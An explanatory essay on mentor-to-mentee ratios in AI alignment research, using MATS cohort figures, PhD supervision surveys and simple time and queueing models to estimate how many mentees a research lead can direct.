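# How many mentees can one alignment research lead direct?

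## What a research lead does for a mentee, and what the ratio counts

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems act as their developers and users intend. Newcomers usually learn it by working under a research lead, or mentor, an experienced researcher who guides the direction of their projects and judges their work. These junior researchers are mentees, whom some programmes call scholars or fellows. Leads take on mentees in company and non-profit teams, in university groups, and in fellowships, which place each mentee with a mentor for a few months. One fellowship, MATS (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars), runs from Berkeley and London and publishes long accounts of its cohorts.

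The mentee ratio is the number of mentees one lead directs at once. A field with a hundred leads can train two hundred people at a time if each lead can direct two, and eight hundred if each can direct eight. Most fellowships and labs settle on a handful of mentees per lead or fewer, and few explain how they chose that number.

The number of mentees a lead can direct matters because leads are scarce. In the last quarter of 2025, MATS held 23 interviews with hiring managers, research leads and funders across AI safety. According to the interviewees, a shortage of senior people who can supervise others is a major bottleneck for technical organisations. Even with funding, a senior researcher can take on only so many juniors before the quality of mentoring drops, and an organisation that grows too fast can overwhelm its supervisors. MATS did not quantify these limits, saying only that a senior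 researcher can take on "a limited number" of juniors.

The interviews are weak evidence for anything more exact. MATS picked the organisations from its own understanding of the field and spoke mostly to people on the technical side. John Teichman conducted, analysed and wrote up all the interviews himself, and MATS describes the result as a synthesis of impressions, not a quantitative study. The report's forerunner, by yams, Jones and colleagues, drew on 31 interviews from early 2024. MATS also has a stake in the conclusion, since it runs a mentoring programme and raises money for it. Still, the interviewees are the people who have to do the supervising or pay for it, and the finding is not uniform. Some large, established organisations had room for more people but could not hire them because of internal headcount rules.

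Because of the shortage, organisations that cannot spare time for training look for people who need almost none, and they rely heavily on references from people they trust who have worked with the candidate. A lead's opinion of a mentee can therefore matter as much to the mentee's career as anything the lead teaches.

### The lead's work

The US National Academies define mentorship as a sustained working alliance that helps people grow through career and psychosocial support. They list guidance, skill development and sponsorship as career support. In an alignment project, this amounts to four jobs.

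The lead helps to choose the question. Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues' retrospective on the winter 2023–24 MATS cohort found that mentors most often "shaped" their scholars' projects, while some assigned a topic or offered a list to pick from. According to MATS's *Program Overview*, mentor and scholar typically settle the direction together, and the scholar should grow more independent as the weeks pass. Meanwhile, the mentee relies on the lead's research taste, the ability to pick promising questions and drop poor ones without constant guidance. MATS asks scholars to rate their own taste out of ten. A one means the scholar needs significant guidance on direction, an eight means they can usually find fruitful directions alone, and a ten means they could lead a research team.

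The lead also removes obstacles, such as a bug nobody can find, a shortage of computing time, an important paper the mentee doesn't know about, or a quarrel between collaborators. Much of this work does not need a senior scientist. MATS gives part of it to research managers, who track mentees' progress and solve problems but don't set the scientific direction.

A research lead also reviews results and drafts. A team of mentors from New York University told applicants to the winter cohort to expect a one-hour meeting each week for each project, occasional individual meetings, detailed comments on drafts, and replies to messages typically within 48 hours.

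Finally, the lead evaluates the mentee. Halfway through that winter, mentors scored their scholars on technical depth, breadth of knowledge, taste and understanding of how their research might reduce AI risk. They also named the career steps each scholar could probably achieve within a year. MATS now decides which fellows may stay for another six to twelve months based on the mentor's endorsement and a double-blind review of the fellow's work.

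Of these jobs, general teaching is the one a lead can do for the most people at once, because a lecture takes about as long to give to a large audience as to a small one. Before the main phase of the winter 2023–24 cohort, Neel Nanda, who leads a team at Google DeepMind working on interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a trained model), ran a remote training month for 30 candidates and 14 auditors. He did research live in front of them, lectured and brainstormed open problems.

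Advice on a question or a draft helps only the mentees who share it. A lead can discuss direction with two mentees in one meeting if they work on the same project, but mentees on unrelated projects need separate meetings, and the lead has to keep both sets of details in mind. Mentees also mention some obstacles only in private. One MATS mentor replaced group meetings with individual ones after scholars passed on their feedback through a research manager. Turner and Cloud, who run a MATS stream together (a stream is the group of mentees under one mentor or a few co-operating mentors), use both formats. Each week, Turner meets each scholar alone for about 45 minutes, and the whole team has lunch together.

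Judging one mentee saves a lead almost no time in judging another. When mentees share a project, judging them can be harder, because the lead sees a joint result and has to work out who had the idea and who ran the experiments.

### Four things "ratio" can mean

People quote a "mentor-to-mentee ratio" for at least four different quantities:

- the cohort average, which is all of a programme's mentees divided by all of its mentors;
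- the number of mentees one lead directs at the same time, which is the mentee ratio proper;
- the number of separate projects one lead directs;
- the size of the group that the typical mentee is in.

The cohort average is the easiest ratio to find, but it depends on who counts as a mentor. Rocket and colleagues report 63 scholars and 20 mentors at the start of their retrospective but later name 23 mentors, so the average is either 3.2 or 2.7 scholars per mentor. Neither average shows how many people any particular mentor had.

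The mentee ratio counts the people a lead directs at the same time. Neel Nanda has worked with about 60 scholars so far, according to *Neel Nanda*, his profile on the MATS website, but that total covers several years. In the winter 2023–24 cohort he had ten. Counting only the newest arrivals gives too low a number. About three quarters of MATS fellows now continue into the extension, so a lead who takes four fellows, keeps three of them on and then accepts four from the next cohort is directing seven people, while the programme's list for that cohort shows four. The three who stayed on should by then need less attention. Employees, students and interns outside the fellowship also add to the number.

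A lead can have far fewer projects than mentees. Nanda's candidates did their research sprint in pairs, and the pairs he accepted continued the same projects in the main phase. If all ten scholars stayed in their pairs, he had ten mentees and five projects.

When leads have unequal numbers of mentees, the average group size across mentees is larger than the cohort average, which is the number of mentees per lead. The cohort average counts each group once, but an average across mentees counts a group of twelve twelve times and a group of two twice. Suppose four leads have two mentees each and a fifth has twelve. The cohort average is 20 divided by 5, or four. The average across mentees is eight, because twelve of the twenty are in the largest group.

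Feld and Grofman (1977), in *Variation in Class Size, the Class Size Paradox, and Some Consequences*, worked this out for university teaching. At the State University of New York at Stony Brook in spring 1974, the average class had about 40 students, and the average student was in a class of 147. They showed that the students' average divided by the university's average equals

1 + (variance of class size) ÷ (mean class size)²

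so the two agree only when all classes are the same size. In the example of the five leads the variance is 16 and the squared mean is also 16, which gives a factor of two.

The MATS winter cohort shows a milder case. Suppose there were 20 streams and the 53 scholars outside Nanda's were spread as evenly as possible over the other 19. The average scholar was then in a group of about 4.0, compared with an average of 3.2 scholars per stream, and any unevenness among the other 19 would push the first figure higher. MATS made the streams unequal on purpose. It had too little money to give most mentors all the scholars they wanted, so it allocated places by how valuable one more scholar would be to each mentor, up to a cap the mentor named. An experienced mentor might get four places before a newer one got any, but the newer mentor might get a first scholar before the experienced one got an eighth.

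A funder needs the cohort average to know how many people the field can absorb, but an applicant who wants to know how much attention to expect should ask about the particular stream.

### Four tests of a workable ratio

A ratio can be workable for one purpose and bad for another. It helps to consider separately what the group produces, how the mentees develop, what happens to the lead's own research, and how reliably the lead can judge each mentee.

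The output test measures how much more good research, if any, a group produces as it grows. A larger group can be worth having even if its output grows more slowly than its headcount, a pattern economists call diminishing returns. One MATS mentor said that a benchmark for interpretability methods would not have been done without scholars. Another credited an earlier cohort with an entire line of work on steering vectors, which change a model's behaviour by adding a direction to its internal activations. Both mentors were assessing their own programmes.

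The development test is whether mentees leave better able to do research without the lead. Scholars in the winter cohort rated themselves on ten-point scales at the start and end, and their average ratings rose by 1.93 points for breadth of knowledge, 1.53 for technical depth and 1.35 for research taste. These self-ratings are unreliable because scholars who learn how much there is to know may lower their scores, as Rocket and colleagues suspect some did. The figures are also averages over the whole cohort, so they cannot show whether scholars in large streams gained less.

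The evidence is mixed on whether mentoring helps or hurts the lead's own research. Of the mentors who answered Rocket and colleagues, 74% said that mentoring had taken time from projects they were also pursuing outside MATS. Far fewer mentors reported that scholars had advanced their particular agenda than had hoped for this, which Rocket and colleagues attribute mainly to first-time mentors expecting too much of ten weeks. Yet The Inside View's interview *Neel Nanda on mechanistic interpretability* has a chapter on how mentoring nine people at once helped his research. The effect depends largely on what counts as the lead's own work. A lead whose mentees all pursue his agenda may regard their papers as progress on it, in which case the test of own research partly overlaps with the test of output. If mentees bring their own questions, the time he spends with them is time away from his own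 research.

Programmes discuss the judgement test least. A lead's verdict is reliable if another well-informed judge would reach the same one, and useful if it predicts how the mentee does later. Rocket and colleagues note that scholars may keep quiet about problems because the mentor's evaluation affects whether they can continue and, possibly, whether grantmakers fund them. One mentor valued the research manager as a check on things the scholar did not say directly. Verdicts also cluster near the top of the scale. Mentors thought that 43 of the 56 scholars they evaluated could write a first-author paper for a leading conference within a year, and their average rating of how strongly each scholar deserved further support was 8.1 out of 10. Strict selection surely explains some of this, since MATS had accepted 15% of applicants. But scores that are high for nearly everyone do little to help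 an employer decide whom to hire. MATS's interviewees in 2025 made the same complaint about academic references, which they said describe every student as brilliant.

Supervising more mentees helps a lead judge each one by comparison with the others, but leaves less time to look closely at any of them.

In the winter survey, Rocket and colleagues asked mentors what they would have to give up to take on an additional scholar. For 95% of them, the time would have come out of their own projects, while only 20%, or roughly four people, would have spent less time with their other scholars. The same ratio can therefore pass one test and fail another, since one more mentee per lead would have taken research time from nearly every lead without harming most of the existing mentees. The question was hypothetical, and most mentors had fewer scholars than they had asked for, so the answers describe leads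 with spare capacity. Once a lead has no research time left to give up, each new mentee takes time from the others.

A lead with ten mentees in five pairs can hold five meetings a week and read five drafts, and may well end up with more finished papers than a lead who supervises five people individually. But the lead with pairs will find it harder to judge each mentee's work well enough to write an informative reference. Pairs are a sensible choice if a programme mainly wants papers. If its mentees are about to apply to employers who rely on trusted references, the programme has good reason to add individual meetings, which will lower the number of mentees each lead can take.

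## Ratios in use at fellowships and labs

MATS has published the numbers of mentees and mentors in each cohort from winter 2023–24 to summer 2026, so readers can follow its ratio over time. Although the figures cover a single fellowship, they reflect how many mentees leads at many organisations have agreed to take on, because MATS draws its mentors from AI companies such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, non-profits such as Redwood Research and METR, and the UK AI Security Institute.

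Over this period the cohort average fell from about three mentees per mentor to just over one. For winter 2026, MATS (2026) gives the number of mentors only as "over 50", so the average in that row is an upper limit.

| Cohort | Mentees | Mentors | Cohort average |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS, winter 2023–24 | 63 | 20 or 23 | 3.2 or 2.7 |
| MATS, summer 2024 | about 90 | 40 | about 2.3 |
| MATS, winter 2024–25 | 77 | 38 | 2.0 |
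| MATS, summer 2025 | 98 | 57 | 1.7 |
| MATS, winter 2026 | 87 | over 50 | at most 1.7 |
| MATS, summer 2026 (planned) | 120 | 100 | 1.2 |

The summer 2026 row may be slightly too high. MATS made 126 offers (*How many applicants made it to each stage?*), and 108 people accepted (*Stream–applicant matching*). Neel Nanda chose his fellows separately, and it is unclear whether the 108 include them. MATS (2025) announced about eight places in his stream, so the cohort probably had 108 to 116 fellows, or 1.1 to 1.2 per mentor.

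MATS also reports that it supported 446 fellows with more than 100 mentors over its first four years, or up to about four and a half fellows per mentor. That is not the number of fellows a mentor had at once, because many mentors returned for several cohorts. Seven of the 23 mentors in winter 2023–24 had mentored for MATS before.

The average also varies by subject. For winter 2024–25, MATS sorted its mentors and scholars into five tracks. The agency track covers the theory of how ideal agents behave and interact, and the oversight and control track covers ways to supervise AI systems and limit the harm they can do.

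| Track, winter 2024–25 | Scholars | Mentors | Scholars per mentor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 18 | 7 | 2.6 |
| Oversight and control | 24 | 11 | 2.2 |
| Evaluations | 17 | 8 | 2.1 |
| Agency | 10 | 6 | 1.7 |
| Governance and strategy | 8 | 6 | 1.3 |

Interpretability mentors had twice as many scholars each as governance mentors, but the groups are too small to show that interpretability is easier to supervise. If one of the seven interpretability mentors had eight scholars, the other six would have averaged only 1.7, the same as in the agency track. MATS's choice of mentors also contributed to the difference. After the winter 2023–24 cohort, MATS decided to reduce the share of interpretability in its research, and a year later it accepted only 7 of 24 interpretability mentor applicants, compared with 11 of 18 in oversight and control. It therefore had few interpretability mentors,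 and each had more scholars.

### How MATS sets the number for each mentor

In winter 2023–24, MATS allocated scholars based on the value of one more scholar to each mentor. Because funding was limited, most mentors got fewer scholars than their stated caps. The caps were not strict, though, as some mentors got exactly their cap and two exceeded it.

The stipend affected the ratio independently of the mentors' ability to supervise. Before that cohort, MATS cut scholars' pay from $40 to $30 an hour, which it estimates let it accept about 18 more people. Without them, the cohort would have had about 45 scholars, and the same 20 mentors would have averaged 2.3 each instead of 3.2.

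Good applicants were not scarce either. Mentors accepted between 2.6% and 33% of their applicants, and MATS described those it narrowly rejected as generally quite talented.

MATS nevertheless calls mentors' time its limiting constraint, and gives this as its reason for preferring to reject a strong applicant rather than admit a weak one. The same retrospective also names funding for scholars as a bottleneck. A mentor's time determines the cap, but in winter 2023–24 limited funding kept most mentors below it. MATS expected many more mentors to reach their caps if later cohorts had better funding.

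A year later, for winter 2024–25, MATS used a different procedure. It asked 12 advisers from non-profits, company safety teams, policy institutes and grantmakers to assess the 87 people who had applied to be mentors. For each applicant they knew enough about, advisers could give a score out of ten and the minimum and ideal number of scholars for that person. At least three advisers reviewed every application except one that came in late.

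MATS generally accepted mentor applicants who scored seven or more, and some who scored between five and seven if they made the research more varied. It then used the advisers' scores and recommendations to decide how many scholars each mentor would get. For returning mentors, it also used ratings from research managers and former scholars.

Some leads in this cohort wanted fewer scholars than MATS was willing to give them. MATS offered the unused places to other mentors and to people on its waiting list, but still finished with 77 scholars instead of the planned 80. Those leads were limited by their own capacity or willingness, so more money would not have changed how many scholars they took.

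The advisers' numbers would be useful evidence of how many mentees a particular lead should have, because the advisers know the lead's work but do not benefit from the mentees' help. But MATS keeps individual recommendations confidential, so outsiders cannot check how often advisers recommended two scholars and how often five.

MATS asked mentor applicants how many scholars, on average, they expected to accept, and the 87 published answers added up to about 223, or 2.6 each. This is the broadest evidence from MATS of how many mentees leads think they can handle. However, applicants may have answered with what they thought the programme would offer, and an expected number can be well below the largest number a lead could manage. The 38 mentors whom MATS accepted had 2.0 scholars each. If they had expected as many as the average applicant, or about 97 in total, they received roughly four fifths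 of that number.

### Why the average fell

The lower average number of mentees per mentor in MATS cohorts seems to come mostly from MATS adding mentors faster than mentees and counting every member of a team that mentors together. Leads may also be able to handle fewer people now, but there is less evidence for that in the figures.

Between winter 2023–24 and summer 2026, the number of MATS mentees roughly doubled while the number of mentors grew four- or fivefold. The program had plenty of volunteers to mentor, with applications rising from 87 in winter 2024–25 to 115 for summer 2025, when it had 57 mentors.

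MATS has reasons to spread its places across many mentors, even when experienced mentors would take more people. It wants to support varied research agendas in case some fail, its rule for allocating places can favour new mentors, and it values giving researchers practice at mentoring. This lowers the average number of mentees per mentor even when no lead has reached a limit.

Stream sizes also suggest that capacity did not fall. The median scholar was in a stream of two in summer 2024 and a stream of three in winter 2024–25, although the cohort average fell from 2.3 to 2.0. More mentors had three, four or five scholars than in the previous cohort.

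The two measures can move in opposite directions because they count mentors differently. MATS treated people who mentored the same scholars as one mentor when it calculated stream sizes, but the figure of 38 mentors counts them separately. The streams were also unequal. A median of three means that at least 39 of the 77 scholars were in streams of three or more. Another 30 were in the 15 streams of two, which leaves at most about eight scholars who had a mentor to themselves. These numbers are approximate because some co-mentors had not yet divided up their scholars when MATS published them, but someone who saw only the cohort average would expect many more scholars to have a mentor to themselves.

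Nanda's stream has the same effect on the winter 2023–24 cohort. With 20 mentors, the cohort average is 3.2 scholars per stream and the average scholar is in a stream of about 4.0, as worked out earlier. With the other count of 23 mentors, and the remaining 53 scholars spread as evenly as possible over the other 22 streams, those figures are 2.7 and 3.7. The three extra mentors lower the cohort average by about 13% but the scholar's average by only about 7%, because Nanda's ten scholars are still in a group of ten.

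Extra mentors change a scholar's experience even less when they join existing streams, and such additions probably explain much of the 2026 figure. MATS's *Per-stream-cluster attribute profiles*, an analysis of that summer's selection process, covers 34 streams that took applicants from the empirical track, the programme's largest. It leaves out Nanda's stream and three others that had dropped out. Across all tracks, MATS had about 100 mentors. Some of them worked in theory, policy or other tracks, so the two numbers are not directly comparable, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that many streams had several mentors.

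The number of offers gives a rough check on stream size. Of the 126 offers, 107 went to people who had applied to the empirical track. If all 107 had come from the 34 streams, each stream would have made about three offers. Some of those applicants had also applied to other tracks and may have received their offers there. About one in seven of all offers was also not accepted, so the average empirical stream probably had somewhat under three fellows. If so, streams have shrunk much less since winter 2023–24 than the drop from 3.2 to 1.2 implies.

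Three fellows who share three equally active mentors get as much attention as three fellows with one mentor each, so counting every co-mentor would be fair if they all did a similar share of the work, but in practice the shares differ. In a large joint stream that Anthropic's researchers and their collaborators ran in summer 2026, each project had a primary mentor, who made the main decisions and was the default person to ask for advice. Co-mentors joined project meetings as needed, and some were as involved as the primary mentor, according to MATS. Presumably the other co-mentors were less involved.

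The joint stream is also unusual in that a lead's number of mentees depends partly on how many fellows like the lead's ideas. At the start of the programme, dozens of researchers from Anthropic, Redwood Research, OpenAI and elsewhere pitch projects. Fellows spend about a week trying some of the projects and then submit their preferences. From the second week, the researcher who pitched a project becomes the primary mentor of the fellows assigned to it.

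### What streams offered in 2026

The 2026 stream descriptions give a better idea of what a ratio means in practice, because mentors used them to tell applicants how they planned to work with fellows. MATS tells all fellows to expect at least an hour a week with their mentor. Arrangements beyond that minimum vary a good deal, as these examples from the summer and autumn cohorts show.

| Stream | Scheduled each week | Other contact |
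|---|---|---|
| Agent foundations (the theory of when people can justifiably trust AI) | One hour alone with each fellow, plus two hours as a group | Outside collaborators may join the group |
| Interpretability, Arthur Conmy | One hour as a group | Frequent unscheduled meetings with fellows |
| Alignment Research Center | At least one hour with each fellow, sometimes two or three | About a quarter of the fellow's time goes on working with or learning from other researchers |
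| AI control | One hour | Daily written updates encouraged, with replies typically within two days |
| Science of scheming (autumn), two mentors | One hour | Replies typically within a day, and calls on request |
| Pandemic modelling (autumn) | 30 to 60 minutes | Roughly weekly help from a postdoctoral researcher or PhD student |
| AI and biosecurity (autumn), one fellow | Two half-hours | Replies typically within a day, but no debugging of code |

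A lead who holds group meetings, as Conmy does, can add a fellow without scheduling more time, whereas the agent foundations mentor would need another hour a week. This difference in format shows why a stream of five could be light work for one lead and heavy work for another, though the total weekly hours are a separate limit.

The two formats also suit different kinds of help. Conmy writes that he enjoys being closely involved in projects and finds it easier to steer them than to teach someone from scratch how to run experiments quickly. He is therefore looking for fellows who can already work fast, and such fellows get more from one group meeting a week. In agent foundations, mentor and scholar aim to settle on a topic together by about the second week, which requires longer individual conversations.

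Organisations that host fellows can also offer more people to talk to. The Alignment Research Center, a small non-profit that looks for mathematical explanations of how neural networks behave, pairs each fellow with one mentor, but fellows sit in its offices and some work with several mentors. The pandemic modelling stream belongs to an academic group whose head meets the fellow for up to an hour and has junior colleagues give feedback about once a week. MATS lists the head as the mentor, and the ratio does not count the junior colleagues, who do part of the supervision. Leaving them out makes the ratio look higher than it is, whereas the co-mentors in the Anthropic stream may make a ratio look lower.

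### How many mentees leads choose

Individual leads have chosen to direct between one and about ten mentees. Their reasons differ, and few have to do with how much time they have.

The AI and biosecurity mentor in the table planned for a single fellow. According to the description, the mentor is strongest at strategic direction, based on experience in pandemic preparedness and US research policy, and offers little hands-on help with machine learning or software. The fellow can choose any project the mentor agrees is useful and feasible, and the two may spend the first week trying out several. A lead who starts each project from scratch has little to share between fellows, so a second fellow would be nearly as much work as the first. The mentor does not give this as the reason for taking one fellow, though.

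After MATS, one mentor in the winter 2023–24 cohort planned to take two or three interns at CHAI, a research centre, the next summer. Without the experience, the mentor "might have only had the confidence to take 1-2". The mentor estimated that MATS had enabled them to supervise a given number of people three to six months sooner. In this case the limit was confidence and practice, and it rose after one ten-week programme.

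Other mentors reported something similar, estimating on average that mentoring in that cohort had improved their mentoring ability by 18%. It is unclear what 18% of mentoring ability means, and people tend to believe they have learned something from ten weeks of work. Still, the estimate fits the idea that new leads should start with one or two mentees and add more later. It also suggests another reason programme averages are low. Sixteen of the 23 mentors that winter were new to MATS, and a programme that keeps adding first-time mentors will have a low average even if its experienced mentors could take many more people.

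The 87 would-be mentors who applied expected an average of 2.6 scholars each. This suggests that most would direct two or three mentees from the programme, in addition to any employees or students they already direct.

Nanda is at the top of the range, with ten MATS scholars in winter 2023–24 and about eight planned for summer 2026. He has had far more practice than most other mentors, and he chooses his fellows after watching about 30 candidates work for several weeks, which other leads rarely have the chance to do. His example shows that a lead with both advantages can direct eight or ten people, but it is weak evidence about how many a first-time mentor could manage when choosing from application forms.

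Fellowships also compete for the same leads. During MATS's winter 2023–24 cohort, Constellation, an AI safety office in Berkeley, ran the Astra Fellowship and a scheme for visiting researchers. Some MATS mentors said they would otherwise have spent the winter mentoring for another programme. If a lead splits their capacity between programmes, each programme's figures will understate their total workload.

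Fellows who stay for the extension also add to a lead's total, and more of them overlap now that MATS has begun running three cohorts a year. If a lead takes two fellows from every cohort, six start each year, and at the usual rate four or five of them continue. The lead then has an average of 2.25 continuing fellows at any time if they all stay for six months, or 4.5 if they all stay for a year. Adding the two new fellows brings the total during a cohort to about 4 to 6.5.

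Many leads skip cohorts, so the total is a high estimate for most mentors. It is still the relevant number for a lead deciding whether to accept two more people, because most mentees will still be there when the next cohort arrives.

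## The lead's weekly hours as a limit

A lead who is considering two more people can start by adding up the hours. Suppose the lead sets aside H hours a week for mentoring, spends g of them in meetings with the whole group, and spends m hours on each mentee. The largest number of mentees the lead has time for is then

N = (H − g) ÷ m

A lead who gives one working day a week to mentoring (H = 8) and holds a one-hour group meeting (g = 1) has seven hours left. That is enough for seven mentees at one hour each, 3.5 at two hours, or 2.3 at three hours. The table adds a lead with half a day for mentoring and one with two days, both with the same group meeting.

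| Hours a week for mentoring | One hour per mentee | Two hours per mentee | Three hours per mentee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 1.5 | 1 |
| 8 | 7 | 3.5 | 2.3 |
| 16 | 15 | 7.5 | 5 |

A lead who expects each mentee to take one hour a week, when the true figure is two, will accept twice as many people as they have time for.

Mentees at different stages need different amounts of time, so a lead with a mixed group should add up the hours for each person. In the earlier example, a lead who takes two fellows from every MATS cohort could have 4.5 continuing fellows in the extension at any time. If each new fellow takes two hours a week and each continuing fellow takes half an hour, the lead needs 7.25 hours a week, including the group meeting. If each continuing fellow takes a full hour, the total rises to 9.5 hours and no longer fits into one working day.

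Neel Nanda's stream is a real case where we can apply the formula. For the cohort that began in January 2026, he planned to take about eight scholars and meet each pair for an hour and a half a week while they wrote a paper (*Neel Nanda MATS Applications Open (Due Aug 29)*). Meeting four pairs would take six hours a week, or 45 minutes per scholar. If he also held a one-hour group meeting, he would have one hour of an eight-hour day left to read four papers in progress and answer messages, so the plan probably takes him more than a day a week. Meeting each scholar separately for an hour and a half would take twelve hours.

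### How many hours one mentee takes

Scholars in MATS's winter 2023–24 cohort reported that their mentor spent a median of 2.0 hours and a mean of 3.0 hours a week communicating with them, so a minority of scholars got far more time than the rest. On its programme page for the following winter, MATS told applicants to expect one to two hours a week with their mentor, plus more frequent contact on Slack.

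Rocket, Gil and colleagues (2023), who reviewed the summer 2023 cohort, found that mentors fell into two clusters, one spending much more time with scholars than the other. Few mentors were therefore near these averages, and a lead who has mentored before would do better to use their own past hours. The review also found that about half of the scholars had mentors who discussed only the high-level questions of a project, while the other half had mentors who got involved in the details of the implementation. Involvement in details was not correlated with time spent, so a lead who plans to give only strategic advice can't assume that mentees will take little time.

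The winter figures also give a rough check on H. If all 63 scholars received the mean of 3.0 hours, mentors spent 189 hours a week, or 9.5 hours each if there were 20 mentors and 8.2 hours each if there were 23. The summer 2023 cohort had 60 scholars and 15 mentors, so at one to two hours per scholar the average mentor spent four to eight hours a week. Eight hours a week is thus a reasonable figure for a MATS mentor, though the hours probably varied between mentors.

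Scholars' reports overstate m when meetings are shared, because each scholar counts the same hour. Suppose a lead meets three scholars individually for an hour each and then meets all three together for another hour. Each scholar reports two hours, for a total of six, but the lead has spent only four. Putting m = 2 and g = 1 into the formula counts the group hour once for each scholar and again in g. With H = 8, the formula then gives 3.5 mentees, although the lead has time for seven.

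The reports also leave out work that scholars don't see. The lead may reread the previous week's notes and look at new plots before a meeting, then comment on a draft or find a paper afterwards. Scholars may not have counted messages as communication. A one-hour meeting with 20 minutes of preparation, half an hour of reading and ten minutes of messages takes the lead two hours.

Reported hours are likely to be too low for a lead who mostly meets mentees one-on-one and reads their drafts closely, and too high for one who mostly holds group meetings. Two hours is a sensible starting value for a lead without their own records, and one to three hours covers most of the figures MATS has published.

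### Supervision hours in PhD programmes

Doctoral students often get less time than MATS scholars. In a 2025 *Nature* survey of more than 3,700 doctoral students around the world, about half said their supervisor spent less than one hour a week with them. The share was 61% in the United Kingdom and 60% in Germany, whereas 60% of students in India got at least an hour, according to an editorial on the results by Nature (2025). The UK share has changed little since a 2020 report, summarised by the higher education news site Wonkhe, put it at 63%.

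Powell (2025), in *Charting the STEM PhD student landscape*, reports that of 568 students in the US, 273 had less than an hour a week, 249 had one to three hours and 43 had more than three. The typical American student therefore gets about an hour a week.

FNRS's *Supervision during PhD* draws on a Belgian survey in which 836 PhD holders said how often they had met their supervisor to discuss their research. Of these, 178 had met several times a week and 156 only once a month. Most said that their supervisor had one to four other doctoral candidates at the time, making groups of two to five. Many alignment streams are close to that size, but this count leaves out the supervisors' postdocs, master's students and technicians.

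At 45 minutes a week per student, a lead with eight hours a week and a one-hour group meeting would have time for nine students. Nine may be too many. In the surveys, 69% of students worldwide with less than an hour a week were at least moderately satisfied with their PhD, compared with about 82% of those with more. In the US the figures were 72% and 81%. American students with at least an hour were also more likely to agree that the PhD had matched their expectations (65% compared with 49%).

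These are correlations in what students say about themselves. Students who get on well with their supervisor may ask for more meetings, and a supervisor who never has time may be a poor supervisor in other ways. Too few students had a third or fourth hour to tell whether it helps.

A PhD is also a poor model for a fellowship because it lasts much longer. A student who gets 45 minutes a week for 48 weeks a year over four years has 144 hours with the supervisor, while a MATS scholar who gets two hours a week for ten weeks has 20. A PhD supervisor who misses a problem one month can deal with it the next, but by then a fellowship may be nearly over.

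At the other extreme, some programmes pay people to do little except mentor. Stanford Data Science's *Technical Mentor FAQ* describes a summer post in which one mentor guides a single team of four students. The post is normally full-time, though Stanford will consider half-time mentors who have their own research to do. In a 40-hour week, that is five to ten hours per student, including time spent running training sessions. An alignment lead with eight hours a week could give that much help to only one mentee.

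### How often a mentee needs help

m is easier to estimate when a lead breaks it into how many times a mentee gets stuck each week and how long it takes to help each time. *Organization and Inequality in a Knowledge Economy* (Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg, 2005), which builds on earlier work by Garicano, uses the same idea to model firms in which workers handle the common problems and pass the rare ones up to a manager.

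In the model, each worker meets one problem per unit of time. A worker knows enough to solve a share q of the problems and takes the rest, 1 − q, to the manager. Each question takes h units of the manager's time, where h is less than one. The manager spends this time even if they don't know the answer, since they still have to listen and work out what the problem is.

With n workers, the manager spends n × (1 − q) × h on questions. A manager who does nothing else has one unit of time to spend, so the number of workers they can support is

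n = 1 ÷ (h × (1 − q))

Suppose a mentee works through ten problems in a 40-hour week, at four hours each, and can solve 60% of them alone. The other four each take the lead half an hour, which is one eighth of the time a mentee spends on a problem, so h is 0.125. A lead who answered questions all week could support 1 ÷ (0.125 × 0.4) = 20 mentees. A lead with only seven hours a week for questions could support 3.5. This matches the earlier formula, because four half-hour questions make m = 2.

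In this model, two leads with equal hours can have very different limits, because the limit depends on the share of problems that mentees can't solve. If mentees can solve 80% of their problems instead of 60%, they ask half as many questions and the lead can support twice as many of them. Going from 90% to 95% also doubles the number. Among strong mentees, a small difference in skill therefore has a large effect on how many a lead can direct. This is one reason for a lead to spend time selecting mentees, as Nanda does when he watches candidates work for several weeks.

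In Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg's model, the most knowledgeable managers work with the most knowledgeable workers, because easy questions would waste an expert's time. Those managers also have the largest teams. By this logic, the leads with the best research taste should take more mentees than other leads, choose the strongest ones, and leave beginners to less experienced mentors. That may not be good for the beginners.

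Mentees may learn less when help is easier to get. If communicating becomes easier, for instance because lead and mentee share an office, the model predicts larger teams, but also that workers learn less and leave more problems to the manager. That may be fine for a firm, but it is a concern for a fellowship that wants its mentees to become independent, since a lead who answers every message within minutes can direct more people while teaching each of them less. If knowledge itself becomes easier to get, for instance through better databases and search, the model also predicts larger teams, but with workers solving more problems on their own.

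Mentees who work faster can take up more of a lead's time. *Generative AI and Organizational Structure in the Knowledge Economy* (2025) extends this type of model to firms where AI does part of the workers' job. In the extended model, as AI takes over more tasks, the best number of workers per manager first falls and then rises. It may fall because workers who finish routine tasks sooner reach hard ones more often. In the example above, a mentee who gets through 20 problems a week and still can't solve 40% of them brings the lead eight questions a week, and m doubles to four hours.

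Research differs from the model in ways that mostly lower the number of mentees a lead can direct. Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg assume that a manager knows everything the workers know and more. But a mentee often knows the code and the data better than the lead does, and has to explain a good deal before the lead can help. The model also assumes that workers always know when they have failed to solve a problem. A junior researcher can wrongly believe that an experiment worked and not ask for help, so the lead has to spend time checking work even when a mentee has no questions.

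Suppose checking takes half an hour a week per mentee. A lead with seven hours a week could then direct at most 14 people, even if none of them ever got stuck. If each mentee also asks two questions a week that take half an hour each to answer, m is 1.5 hours and the limit is 4.7. Counting only the questions would give a limit of seven.

### Why a full calendar hurts early

The formula puts a lead at capacity when all their hours are taken. Mentees face delays sooner than that, because their questions arrive unevenly. Two mentees may get stuck on the same morning, after a day when nobody needed help. Unless the lead has spare time, the second mentee has to wait, which delays everyone who asks afterwards.

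The simplest mathematical model of a queue describes this well enough. Questions come in at random, one lead answers them in order, and some take much longer than others. If r is the share of the lead's available time that questions take up, the average wait before the lead starts on a new question is

r ÷ (1 − r)

times the length of an average question. At r = 50% the wait is as long as one question. At 80% it is four questions, and at 90% it is nine.

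This wait is measured in mentoring time, so it takes longer in working days when the lead mentors for only a few hours a week. If the lead mentors for seven hours a week, spread over five working days, one hour of mentoring time takes about 0.7 working days to pass. The table shows the results for questions that take half an hour on average.

| Share of the lead's time in use | Average wait, in mentoring time | Average wait, in working days |
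|---|---|---|
| 50% | 30 minutes | 0.4 |
| 80% | 2 hours | 1.4 |
| 90% | 4.5 hours | 3.2 |

A mentee who gets stuck on Monday morning would hear back from the first lead that day and from the last lead around Thursday, even though the last lead still has 10% of their time free.

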